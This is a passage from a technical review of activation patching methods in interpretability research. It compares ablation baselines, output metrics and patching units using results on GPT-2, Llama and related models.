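Li and Janson compared the methods on all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small, ablating one component at a time on the IOI task. They made counterfactual prompts by replacing the names with random, distinct ones. They also tested counterfactual mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over such prompts.

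| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0412 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 31.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.907 | 1 |

For the median component, about 89% of the loss under zero ablation was avoidable without giving the model more information about the prompt. Under mean ablation, two thirds was still avoidable. How each method ranks the components matters more for localization, and zero ablation's ranking agreed least with that of counterfactual ablation. This doesn't show that zero ablation's ranking is the least accurate, since nobody knows the true importance of each component. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation for comparison because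 they consider it perhaps the best of the earlier methods at isolating the effect of deletion.

Optimal and counterfactual ablation gave similar losses for the median component, but the average loss was about eight times as high with counterfactual ablation. A minority of components must account for most of that gap. They presumably include heads that carry names, since a counterfactual value from such a head inserts a wrong name as well as removing the right one.

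Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL with optimal constants in place of Gaussian noise. With noise, restoring five attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability. With optimal constants, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. Around layers 15 to 23, which seem to matter little, the average fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7%. The method partly guarantees this sharper contrast, because they tuned the constants separately for each restored component to maximize recovery. But that tuning can't explain the lower values in those middle layers.

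### When the choice matters

The replacement value sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on grade-school math problems by 40.6% with zeros and by 36.3% with means, a gap well within the variation between samples.

Agreement between zero and mean ablation is less reassuring when a model's average activations are close to zero, because the two methods then insert almost the same value. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared them across language models on tests of grammar. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are close to zero, the resulting drops in accuracy had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero, the correlation was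 only 0.541.

The choice of replacement value matters much more when researchers keep a few components and replace all the others. In one such test in *Through the Looking Glass*, the model kept 33% of its predictions with zeros but only 3% with resampled values. Zeros preserve more predictions partly because they also remove components that oppose the predicted answer. The replacement value can also change which method is best for finding components. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods that did well with counterfactual values did much worse with zeros.

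### Objections to each baseline

Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do without a component, which may not reflect what the component does in a normal run. Suppose a component outputs 10 on every prompt and later layers depend on that 10. Mean, resample and optimal ablation all insert 10, so performance doesn't change, and only zero ablation reveals the dependence. An optimal constant can also supply something useful on all of the task's prompts, such as a general push toward names, even if the component never provided it. Ablating many components gives more opportunity for this, because the experimenter tunes many constants together.

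In a later test, Mueller and colleagues also found no clear advantage to using optimal constants to find circuits. Circuits discovered with optimal constants scored about the same as those discovered with means, and below those discovered with counterfactual values. The researchers expected counterfactual values to do better because they also used them to score the circuits. They had simplified the optimal-constant method, too, by learning the constants beforehand instead of together with the circuit.

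The mean is a vector that never occurs, and it can also reveal the prompt. When each token position has its own mean and the prompts differ in length, only the longest prompt may reach the last position, so the mean there is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson average positions separately but pool the later ones to avoid this.

Counterfactual replacement values come from a matched prompt and, by design, retain some information about the original. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the matched prompt has the same template and length, so a component's replacement value still reflects the structure of the sentence. This is a flaw only if that structure is part of what the experiment is meant to study. Some tasks also have no good matched prompts.

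### How far interventions push activations off-distribution

Almost any internal intervention creates a combination of values that the model never produces. Li and Janson note that the other neurons in a layer nearly determine the value of any one neuron, so changing it alone breaks that relationship. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric version in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural activations fill a disk of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which lies outside the disk, $\sqrt{2}$ from its center. They prove that a box aligned with the axes is the only convex shape that avoids this problem.

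Being off-distribution is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. They construct a small network in which one unit computes

$$\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

Class A inputs produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs 0 on all four. To turn B into A, an experimenter might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B vector becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit's output rises to 0.5. The network's other units stay at 0, so this unit alone changes the answer to A. The network never uses this unit to recognize class A, even though the experiment appears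 to confirm that the added direction encodes the class.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and disabling them showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

Measuring how far the altered activation lay from natural ones was little help in detecting successes that relied on a planted pathway. On a pronoun task, nearest-neighbor distance scored 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. Those successes therefore tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did, perhaps because a small change was enough to trigger the pathway. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction, scored from 0.28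 to 0.82. This inconsistency is a problem for tools such as *reward-lens*, which uses Mahalanobis distance to flag unreliable patches.

Liu and Chen had more success when they restricted later neurons to the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This test worked well (0.82 to 1.00) when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unnatural.

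In unmodified models, the same check gave mostly reassuring results. No successful full patch relied on out-of-range neurons for more than a typical decision margin, and at most 0.8% of successes did under any standard intervention. But the check covered only MLP neurons at the last token, and it rarely detected unnatural combinations. In models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of the cases with out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6% of those with only unnatural combinations.

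Liu and Chen tested neither zero nor mean ablation, so their results don't show whether either is reliable. The results do give some reason for caution about optimized replacements. When Liu and Chen trained an intervention to find a direction that changed the model's pronoun, 81–100% of its successes went mainly through planted pathways, provided those pathways pushed neurons out of range. Optimal ablation also searches for the value that works best, so it could in principle exploit a hidden pathway to preserve an answer.

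Replacements closer to the clean activation at least reduce one source of distortion. In six IOI heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the inserted activation gradually from its clean value to its counterfactual value, and its interaction with the rest of the model grew roughly in proportion to its distance from the clean value.

### Matching the baseline to the question

Zero ablation suits questions about removing components, such as which heads could be pruned. It also suits models that have learned to treat zero as a missing component, which can happen when they are trained with dropout, since dropout randomly zeroes components. But Li and Janson expect dropout to spread a computation over more components, which would make it harder to localize.

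Counterfactual ablation is better for finding which components carry a particular difference between prompts. Mean ablation is often enough for a quick test of whether a component's variation across a task matters, especially if later layers respond roughly linearly.

Resampling is a demanding test of the claim that a component is irrelevant. If replacing the component's value with values from random prompts leaves the predictions intact, neither the lost information nor the misleading information mattered. A large loss is harder to interpret, because the misleading information (spoofing) may have caused most of it. Optimal ablation can help separate the two effects. If using a single optimized constant as the replacement avoids most of the loss, the model needed little information from that component on this task.

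## Choosing the metric

A patched run produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers have to reduce these logits to a single number. When the answer is one token, such as "Paris", they commonly use one of five metrics. These metrics can rank the same patches differently, and some can miss a component altogether.

### Five metrics

Let $r$ be the correct answer and $r'$ the chosen wrong answer. For each token $t$, $z_t$ is its logit and $p(t)$ its probability.

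| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Probability | $p(r)$ |
| Log probability | $\log p(r)$ |
| Logit difference | $z_r - z_{r'}$ |
| KL divergence from the clean output | $\sum_t p_{\text{clean}}(t) \log \frac{p_{\text{clean}}(t)}{p(t)}$ |
| Accuracy | 1 if $r$ has the highest logit, otherwise 0 |

The effect of a denoising patch is the increase in the metric from the corrupted run to the patched run. For KL divergence, the effect is the decrease, because a lower value means the output is closer to that of the clean run.

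Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens: "Paris", "Rome" and "the". As before, the clean prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and the corrupted prompt is about the Colosseum. Three patches each change one logit of the corrupted run by 3.

| | Clean | Corrupted | "Paris" +3 | "Rome" −3 | "the" +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit for "Paris" | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Logit for "Rome" | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
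| Logit for "the" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.005 |
| Log probability of "Paris" | −0.14 | −4.14 | −1.41 | −2.41 | −5.32 |
| Logit difference | 4 | −4 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 3.40 | 1.07 | 1.72 | 4.23 |
| Top token | Paris | Rome | Rome | the | the |

Dividing each effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs gives these normalized effects:

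| | "Paris" +3 | "Rome" −3 | "the" +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.27 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Log probability | 0.68 | 0.43 | −0.29 |
| Logit difference | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| KL divergence | 0.69 | 0.50 | −0.24 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding evidence for "Paris" and removing evidence for "Rome" score equally on logit difference, but adding evidence for "Paris" scores three times as high on probability. The patch that promotes "the" doesn't change the logit difference, but it looks harmful when measured by log probability or KL divergence.

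### Saturation and thresholds

The same change in a logit can produce very different changes in probability. Adding 2 to the correct answer's logit raises its probability from 0.1% to 0.7%, from 30% to 76%, or from 99% to 99.9%, depending on where it started. A component that always adds 2 can seem important on one prompt and irrelevant on another when the metric is probability.

Log probability solves only part of this problem, because it still saturates once the model is nearly certain. It rises by almost 2 in the first case but by only 0.009 in the last. Both measures also depend on the logits of every other token. In the example, lowering the logit for "Rome" raised the probability of "Paris" even though the patch did not raise the logit for "Paris".

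Accuracy jumps when the correct token becomes the top token. If the first patch had raised the "Paris" logit by 3.9 instead of 3, the top token would still be "Rome" and accuracy would be 0. At 4.1, the top token would be "Paris" and accuracy would be 1, although the normalized logit difference would have risen only from 0.49 to 0.51. When many components each contribute a little, using accuracy can lead us to attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to change the top token.

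Heimersheim and Nanda show these distortions in a patching experiment on the Eiffel Tower prompt in GPT-2 medium. The rank of the correct answer changes sharply near layer 15 and hardly changes elsewhere. Near layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produces a steep rise in probability. After that, probability and log probability level off. A researcher who saw only one of these curves could easily misidentify the decisive layer.

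### What a logit difference leaves out

Logit difference depends on the logits of only two tokens, which is often an advantage. Zhang and Nanda point out that in the IOI task, a head that raises the logits of all names equally is useful to the model but does not help it choose between "Mary" and "John", so the head's effect does not show up in the logit difference.

The disadvantage is that the difference can rise because the wrong answer's score fell. The corrupted run usually favors the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that only damages the model tends to shrink that answer's lead. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules in a prompt, also counts a patch as changing the answer only if the two possible answers together still have a probability of at least 0.30.

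With more than two options, there may be no obvious wrong answer whose logit to subtract. For questions with four options, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct answer's logit with the change in the average logit of all four. This also captures the effect of components that suppress the wrong options.

Other tasks have many correct answers. For "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) adds up the probabilities of 42 to 99 and subtracts those of 00 to 41. Zhang and Nanda instead subtract sums of logits on this task, which avoids saturation but can introduce an error. If the starting year is 45, there are 54 later years and 45 earlier ones, so adding 1 to every logit would raise the metric by 9 without changing any of the probabilities.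 Subtracting average logits avoids this problem.

### What KL divergence adds

KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so researchers don't have to choose a wrong answer to compare with the correct one. It also picks up changes unrelated to the task, such as the increased probability of "the" in the example.

The divergence also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a patch made the model more or less confident in the right answer. In the example, a patch to the clean run that raises the logit for "Paris" by 2 gives a divergence of 0.14, and so does one that lowers it by 1.35.

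*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, gives the measure a direction by comparing the patched output with both unpatched ones:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{corrupted}} \,\|\, p_{\text{patched}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, p_{\text{patched}})$$

This increases as the output moves away from the corrupted run and toward the clean one. Expanding both terms shows that, for a given pair of prompts, it equals a constant plus

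$$\sum_t \left( p_{\text{clean}}(t) - p_{\text{corrupted}}(t) \right) z_t$$

where $z_t$ is the patched logit. The directional version is therefore a logit difference spread over the whole vocabulary, in which each token counts only as much as its probability differs between the two unpatched runs. In the three-token example, it is 0.85 times the ordinary logit difference, and "the" drops out. This helps to explain why the study found only marginal differences between the two metrics.

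KL divergence also fails in basic attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients. The divergence is at its minimum in the unpatched clean run, so its gradient there is zero, and so is every estimate. Hanna and colleagues avoid this by averaging gradients over blends of the clean and corrupted inputs.

Rounding is another problem, because the formula adds positive and negative terms that nearly cancel when two outputs are similar. If the probabilities differ by one part in 10,000, the divergence is around $10^{-8}$, which is smaller than the typical rounding error of 32-bit numbers. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checked the scores that a circuit-finding library gave to connections between components, counting a score as wrong if it was negative, which is mathematically impossible, or off by more than 10%. With 32-bit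 numbers, 19% of scores were wrong for IOI in GPT-2 small, 46% for the year task in the same model, and 59% for IOI in GPT-2 medium.

These errors affected only tiny scores and left the 1,000 highest-scoring connections unchanged, so they matter mainly to researchers who use a very low cutoff. But with 16-bit numbers, only 38% of the top 1,000 connections in GPT-2 medium were correct. That rose to 99.9% when Yang and colleagues calculated the divergence directly from the logits instead of from rounded probabilities.

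### Zhang and Nanda's comparisons

To test how much the metric matters for factual recall, Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, at each token position. They added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens. With token replacement, this ratio was 4.33 by probability but only 1.22 by logit difference. With Gaussian noise, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so changing the metric changed which position seemed more important.

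Zhang and Nanda do not explain the gap, but one likely cause is that probability exaggerates the effects of patches that bring the answer close to the top of the model's predictions. Meng and colleagues measured effects by probability when they found the early site at the last subject token, so that token's prominence may come partly from the metric.

Another problem is that probability can miss attention heads that hurt performance. In Zhang and Nanda's IOI sweep, which replaced the second "John" with "Mary", logit difference and KL divergence both identified the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, as harmful, but probability did not identify 11.10.

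The reason is that the corrupted run gave "Mary" a probability of only 0.03 on average. A probability can't fall below zero, so no head could have an effect below −0.03. The average effect over all heads was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015, so their two-standard-deviation rule set the lower threshold at

$$0.003 - 2 \times 0.015 = -0.027$$

Restoring head 11.10 cut the probability of "Mary" by roughly three quarters, from about 0.03 to 0.008 (an effect of −0.022), but the probability had to fall to about 0.003 for the head to be flagged. With Gaussian noise, the corrupted run gave "Mary" a probability of 0.13, which left more room for a drop, and the probability metric flagged both heads.

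A stronger corruption makes probability even worse at detecting negative heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer was 0.0005 before any patch. Probability then detected neither negative head, while logit difference could still detect them.

KL divergence does not reliably detect negative heads. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the first "John" and "Mary", it detected neither negative head. On the year task with token replacement, however, it was the only one of the three metrics to detect one. They recommend logit difference and generally advise against probability, but consider KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits.

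### Dividing by a small gap

Normalization makes prompt pairs comparable only if their clean and corrupted runs clearly differ. Suppose 99 pairs each have a gap of 6 in logit difference, and a patch recovers 3 of it, for a score of 0.5. In one more pair, the gap is only 0.01 and the patch raises the logit difference by 1, for a score of 100. The average score is then about 1.5, three times the typical score. Dividing the average effect by the average gap instead gives 0.50.

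*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had obtained their faithfulness score of 87% by averaging the logit differences first and then dividing. When Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, the result was substantially higher, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

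Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced such extremes to the denominator. They measured how far a circuit's normalized score was from the ideal of 1 on sentences that call for a singular or plural verb. For one sentence pair in GPT-2 small, this error was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections but about 80 with a larger one. The worst scores usually came from pairs on which the full model's behavior barely changed. Without normalization, the circuit's error on such pairs tended to be smaller than on others.

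Dividing averages is more stable, but it gives more weight to pairs with large gaps and can hide prompts on which the patch has the opposite of its average effect. It also fails if the average gap is close to zero. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore calculates a ratio only after checking that the confidence interval for its denominator excludes zero. Another option is to select prompts. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), which measures a model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence, keeps only examples on which the clean and corrupted runs clearly favor opposite tokens.

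Dividing by the corrupted run's probability instead of the gap is even riskier. Zhang and Nanda tried such a metric on arithmetic in GPT-J and found extremely sharp peaks with token replacement. The correct number had almost no probability in the corrupted run, so the division greatly magnified the differences between layers. If a patch raises a probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, the relative increase is 99, even though the model still almost never gives the right answer.

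### Matching the metric to the experiment

An exploratory sweep needs a metric that captures partial and negative contributions, and logit difference is usually the best choice. KL divergence is more useful for confirming that a circuit reproduces the model's whole output. A circuit can match the full model's logit difference by including only half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones, whereas KL divergence penalizes deviations in either direction. Accuracy also suits confirmatory tests, which may only need to check whether the circuit gets the answer right.

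Sometimes the best metric measures something inside the model. To find what influences where a name mover head attends, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest measuring how much it attends to "Mary". *Weight Patching* (2026) compared an internal metric, similarity to a chosen vector, with KL divergence in Llama-3.1-8B. Both metrics produced nearly identical maps of important heads and neurons, though the comparison was visual and covered one task.

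Calculating several metrics takes little extra compute once the patched run is complete. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend doing so, and they trust logit difference most when the results conflict. Agreement between metrics suggests that the result doesn't depend on the choice of metric, but it doesn't rule out a badly chosen corrupted prompt, because all the metrics are calculated from the same runs.

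## Choosing the unit: layers, heads, neurons and subspaces

A patch can replace anything from the whole residual stream at one position to a single direction within it. Patching smaller units localizes a computation more precisely, but there are many more of them to test. For a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small, a sweep over the residual stream takes 180 patches, one for each layer and position. Testing the model's MLP neurons one at a time would take 36,864 patches at each position.

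### What a positive result means at each level

The table shows what a successful denoising patch means for each unit. It runs from coarse to fine, the order in which Heimersheim and Nanda advise searching.

| Unit patched | What success shows |
|---|---|
| Residual stream at one layer and position | The information that distinguishes the prompts has reached this position by this layer, whichever components put it there |
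| Output of an attention or MLP stage | What this stage adds to the stream carries the information, though earlier layers may have computed it |
| Output of one head | This head carries the information, either through where it attends or through what it copies |
| A head's query, key or value | The information affects what the head looks for (query), which positions match (key) or what it copies (value) |
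| One neuron | A single number carries enough of the information to matter, though the neuron may also respond to unrelated things |
| One learned feature | A direction that a separate network found in the model's activations carries the information |
| A direction or subspace | A particular combination of many numbers carries the information, subject to the problems described below |

Patching a coarse unit can show no effect even when its parts have effects, because those effects can cancel. If one head in a layer raises the answer's logit and another lowers it by the same amount, patching the layer's whole attention output leaves that logit unchanged.

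Even a patch to the whole residual stream can be quite specific if the prompts are well matched. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, patched between sentences such as "the linguist will see the student" and "the actor will see the student", each followed by a passive version for the model to complete. As in Agarwal's experiments, the patch worked at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late ones. They then replaced one of the two saved activations with an estimate calculated from learned vectors for words and grammatical roles. Across three models of 8 to 20 billion parameters, the resulting scores correlated at 0.9998 or higher with those from ordinary patching. So on these prompts, patching the whole residual stream amounted to changing which word was the subject. All the sentences had the same structure, so the match may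 be worse on more varied text.

### Patching adjacent layers together

When researchers restore a window of several layers at once, as Meng and colleagues did, they usually plot each score at the window's middle layer. This makes it easy to mistake the joint effect of the window for the effect of that layer alone.

In a factual recall task on GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored each MLP layer separately at the last subject token, added up the effects within each window of layers, and compared the totals with the effects of restoring the whole window at once. With Gaussian noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the peak effect of restoring a whole window was 1.40 times the peak summed effect for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

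Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons. Restoring only one layer leaves later layers adding corrupted outputs at the same position, whereas a joint patch replaces those outputs too. The layers may also compute something together that none can compute alone.

Measuring effects in probability can widen the gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. Suppose an answer has a probability of 8% and restoring each of five layers raises its logit by 0.3. Restoring one layer raises the probability by 2.5 percentage points, so the five separate effects sum to 12.5 points. Restoring all five together raises it by 20 points, 1.6 times as much, even though the layers do not interact. The metric cannot explain the whole gap, because Zhang and Nanda typically found joint peaks at least 20% higher in their other settings, including ones that used logit difference. They recommend trying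 single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

### Patching a subspace

A model may spread one piece of information over many neurons, each of which also carries other information. Patching only some of these neurons then leaves part of the information in place, while patching all of them also replaces unrelated information. Subspace patching replaces only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions.

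Let $h_A$ be the saved activation from prompt A, $h_B$ the activation on prompt B, and $v$ a direction of length 1. The projection $v^\top h$ measures how far an activation extends along $v$. The patch gives $h_B$ the projection of $h_A$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ alone:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

For several perpendicular directions, which form the columns of a matrix $V$, the formula becomes

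$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + VV^\top(h_A - h_B)$$

If $v$ points along one neuron's axis, this is an ordinary neuron patch. If $V$ covers every dimension, it replaces the whole activation.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), finds the subspace by training. Like other interchange interventions, it tests for a variable from a chosen algorithm. In the IOI task, this might be whether the repeated name appears first or second. The procedure is as follows:

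1. Choose a location in the model and a number of dimensions $k$ for the variable.
2. Rotate the activation with a matrix $Q$, so that $z = Qh$, and assign the first $k$ coordinates of $z$ to the variable. The others hold everything else.
3. For a pair of prompts, swap those $k$ coordinates, rotate back and run the rest of the model.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm predicts after the same swap, and adjust $Q$ by gradient descent to reduce the error. The model's own weights stay fixed.
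5. Test the result on new pairs. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer.

The right $k$ is unknown in advance. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes training separately with different values of $k$ and keeping the best. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the subspace's size along with the rotation.

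In the original experiments, DAS found perfect alignments for a variable recording whether two things were equal and for one recording whether one word entailed another. But the entailment representation could be split into representations of the individual words, so a perfect alignment does not show that the model stores the variable as a single unit.

### How a patch can activate a dormant pathway

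Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a subspace patch can produce the predicted answer by a route that the model does not normally use. They illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x, 0, x) \qquad\qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The third unit carries the signal from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would change the output if it were not.

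Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{2}, 0)$. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their projections differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$. The patch therefore adds $(4/\sqrt{2})\,v = (2, 2, 0)$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1) \qquad\qquad y = 2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$$

The output is 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the third unit. Patching only the first or only the second unit would have left the output at 1. Patching the combined direction changes the output because the disconnected unit's activation differs between the inputs, and the dormant unit passes that difference on to the output.

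Transformers have plenty of room for such combinations. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but adds a vector of only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity therefore have no effect on the layer's output, though they can still vary with the input. Makelov and colleagues expect a misleading direction in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

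They tested this on IOI by using DAS to find one direction for the position of the names, first in the neurons of MLP layer 8 and then in the residual stream after that layer. A successful patch should make GPT-2 small choose the repeated name. They then split each direction into a part that later computation reads and a part that it ignores, and patched along each part. For the residual stream this split is approximate, because no direction there is ignored by every later component, so they defined the first part as what the queries of the three name mover heads read.

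| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

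Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but very little of the residual stream direction's. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual stream direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 (1 would mean identical) with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names.

Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. A successful patch in an MLP layer therefore may not be evidence of anything the layer learned. They recommend patching the residual stream, through which all information at a position must pass, and confirming which components write to the direction and read from it.

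### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that real representations often vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a direction with a disconnected part can still accurately describe how the network works.

The splitting test would wrongly reject the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees performs the computation. The part of the unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

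However, this vector has a length of about 0.45, and the projection formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling the vector removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the discrepancy worse. The patch then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5. The rescaled test also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, because a network with one output has only one direction that affects that output. The toy example therefore does not show that the test rejects correct directions, but the test also cannot identify the misleading direction in this example.

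Their objections to the experiments are more practical. They replicated the low accuracy in the MLP (4%) and the high accuracy in the residual stream (70%), and regard 4% as a failure to find anything. They also warn that a large percentage fall in logit difference can be trivial. If the right name's probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves but the answer does not change. The warning is fair in general, but the average logit difference on IOI is about 3.5, so a 47% fall lowers the odds in favor of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with effects of that size could together change the answer.

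Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer, so it gives little evidence about how the model recalls facts in general. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones, as Makelov and colleagues did for IOI.

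The remaining dispute is partly about what counts as a true explanation. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of one, and that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the suspicious direction look like the faithful one. Their case depends on treating heads and MLP layers as meaningful units. The MLP may also really contain two subspaces for name position whose effects cancel until the patch separates them. They think this is unlikely because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair. The random-weight result supports their view, since random weights contain no learned information about names.

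Both groups agree on where the useful signal is. Wu and colleagues traced it through layer 8, where accuracy was about 11% in the stream entering the layer, 48% in the attention output and 69% in the stream leaving it. No single head in that layer scored above 0%, and heads 8.6 and 8.10 together scored below 20%. They infer that the signal is spread across the heads. But accuracy counts only flipped answers, so an individual head could contribute substantially and still score 0%.

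### Which units localize best

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, compares localization methods on shared tasks and models. One track evaluates circuits. It keeps a fraction $k$ of the model's connections, replaces the rest with counterfactual values, and calculates the share $f(k)$ of the full model's logit difference that remains, relative to a model with everything replaced. Two scores summarize the results over many circuit sizes:

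$$\text{performance ratio} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{distance from model} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

Circuits get a high performance ratio by including components that help with the task. A distance near 0 means that the circuits behave like the full model, including the effects of components that hurt task performance. On IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching gave a distance of 0.38 when it selected whole components and 0.03 when it selected connections. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts a component as all of its outgoing connections.

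The other track tests whether a method can find a named variable. For each layer, Mueller and colleagues compared swapping the full vector with swapping selected parts of it: dimensions (which they call neurons), principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), or features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large set. They also tested subspaces from DAS. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

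| Unit | Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | Country of a city | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 77% (91%) | 58% (64%) | 54% (65%) |
| Selected neurons | 66% (73%) | 53% (59%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected principal components | 53% (74%) | 48% (54%) | 37% (56%) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58% (65%) | 50% (57%) | 38% (55%) |
| Full vector | 46% (68%) | 47% (53%) | 35% (45%) |

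DAS did best, and autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons. On IOI, Mueller and colleagues also predicted the logit difference after swapping either the position or the identity of the repeated name in the four S-inhibition heads. Using DAS subspaces instead of whole heads reduced the squared error from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for identity.

DAS had an advantage because it could build new directions for each variable, while the other methods could only select from existing ones. The benchmark also tests variables that researchers specify in advance, whereas autoencoders can reveal features that nobody thought to look for. For known concepts, though, training with labels helps. Zhang and McCoy checked how reliably features were more active when a given word filled a given grammatical role. Ordinary autoencoders scored 73–98% across six models, and versions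 trained with labels scored at least 97%.

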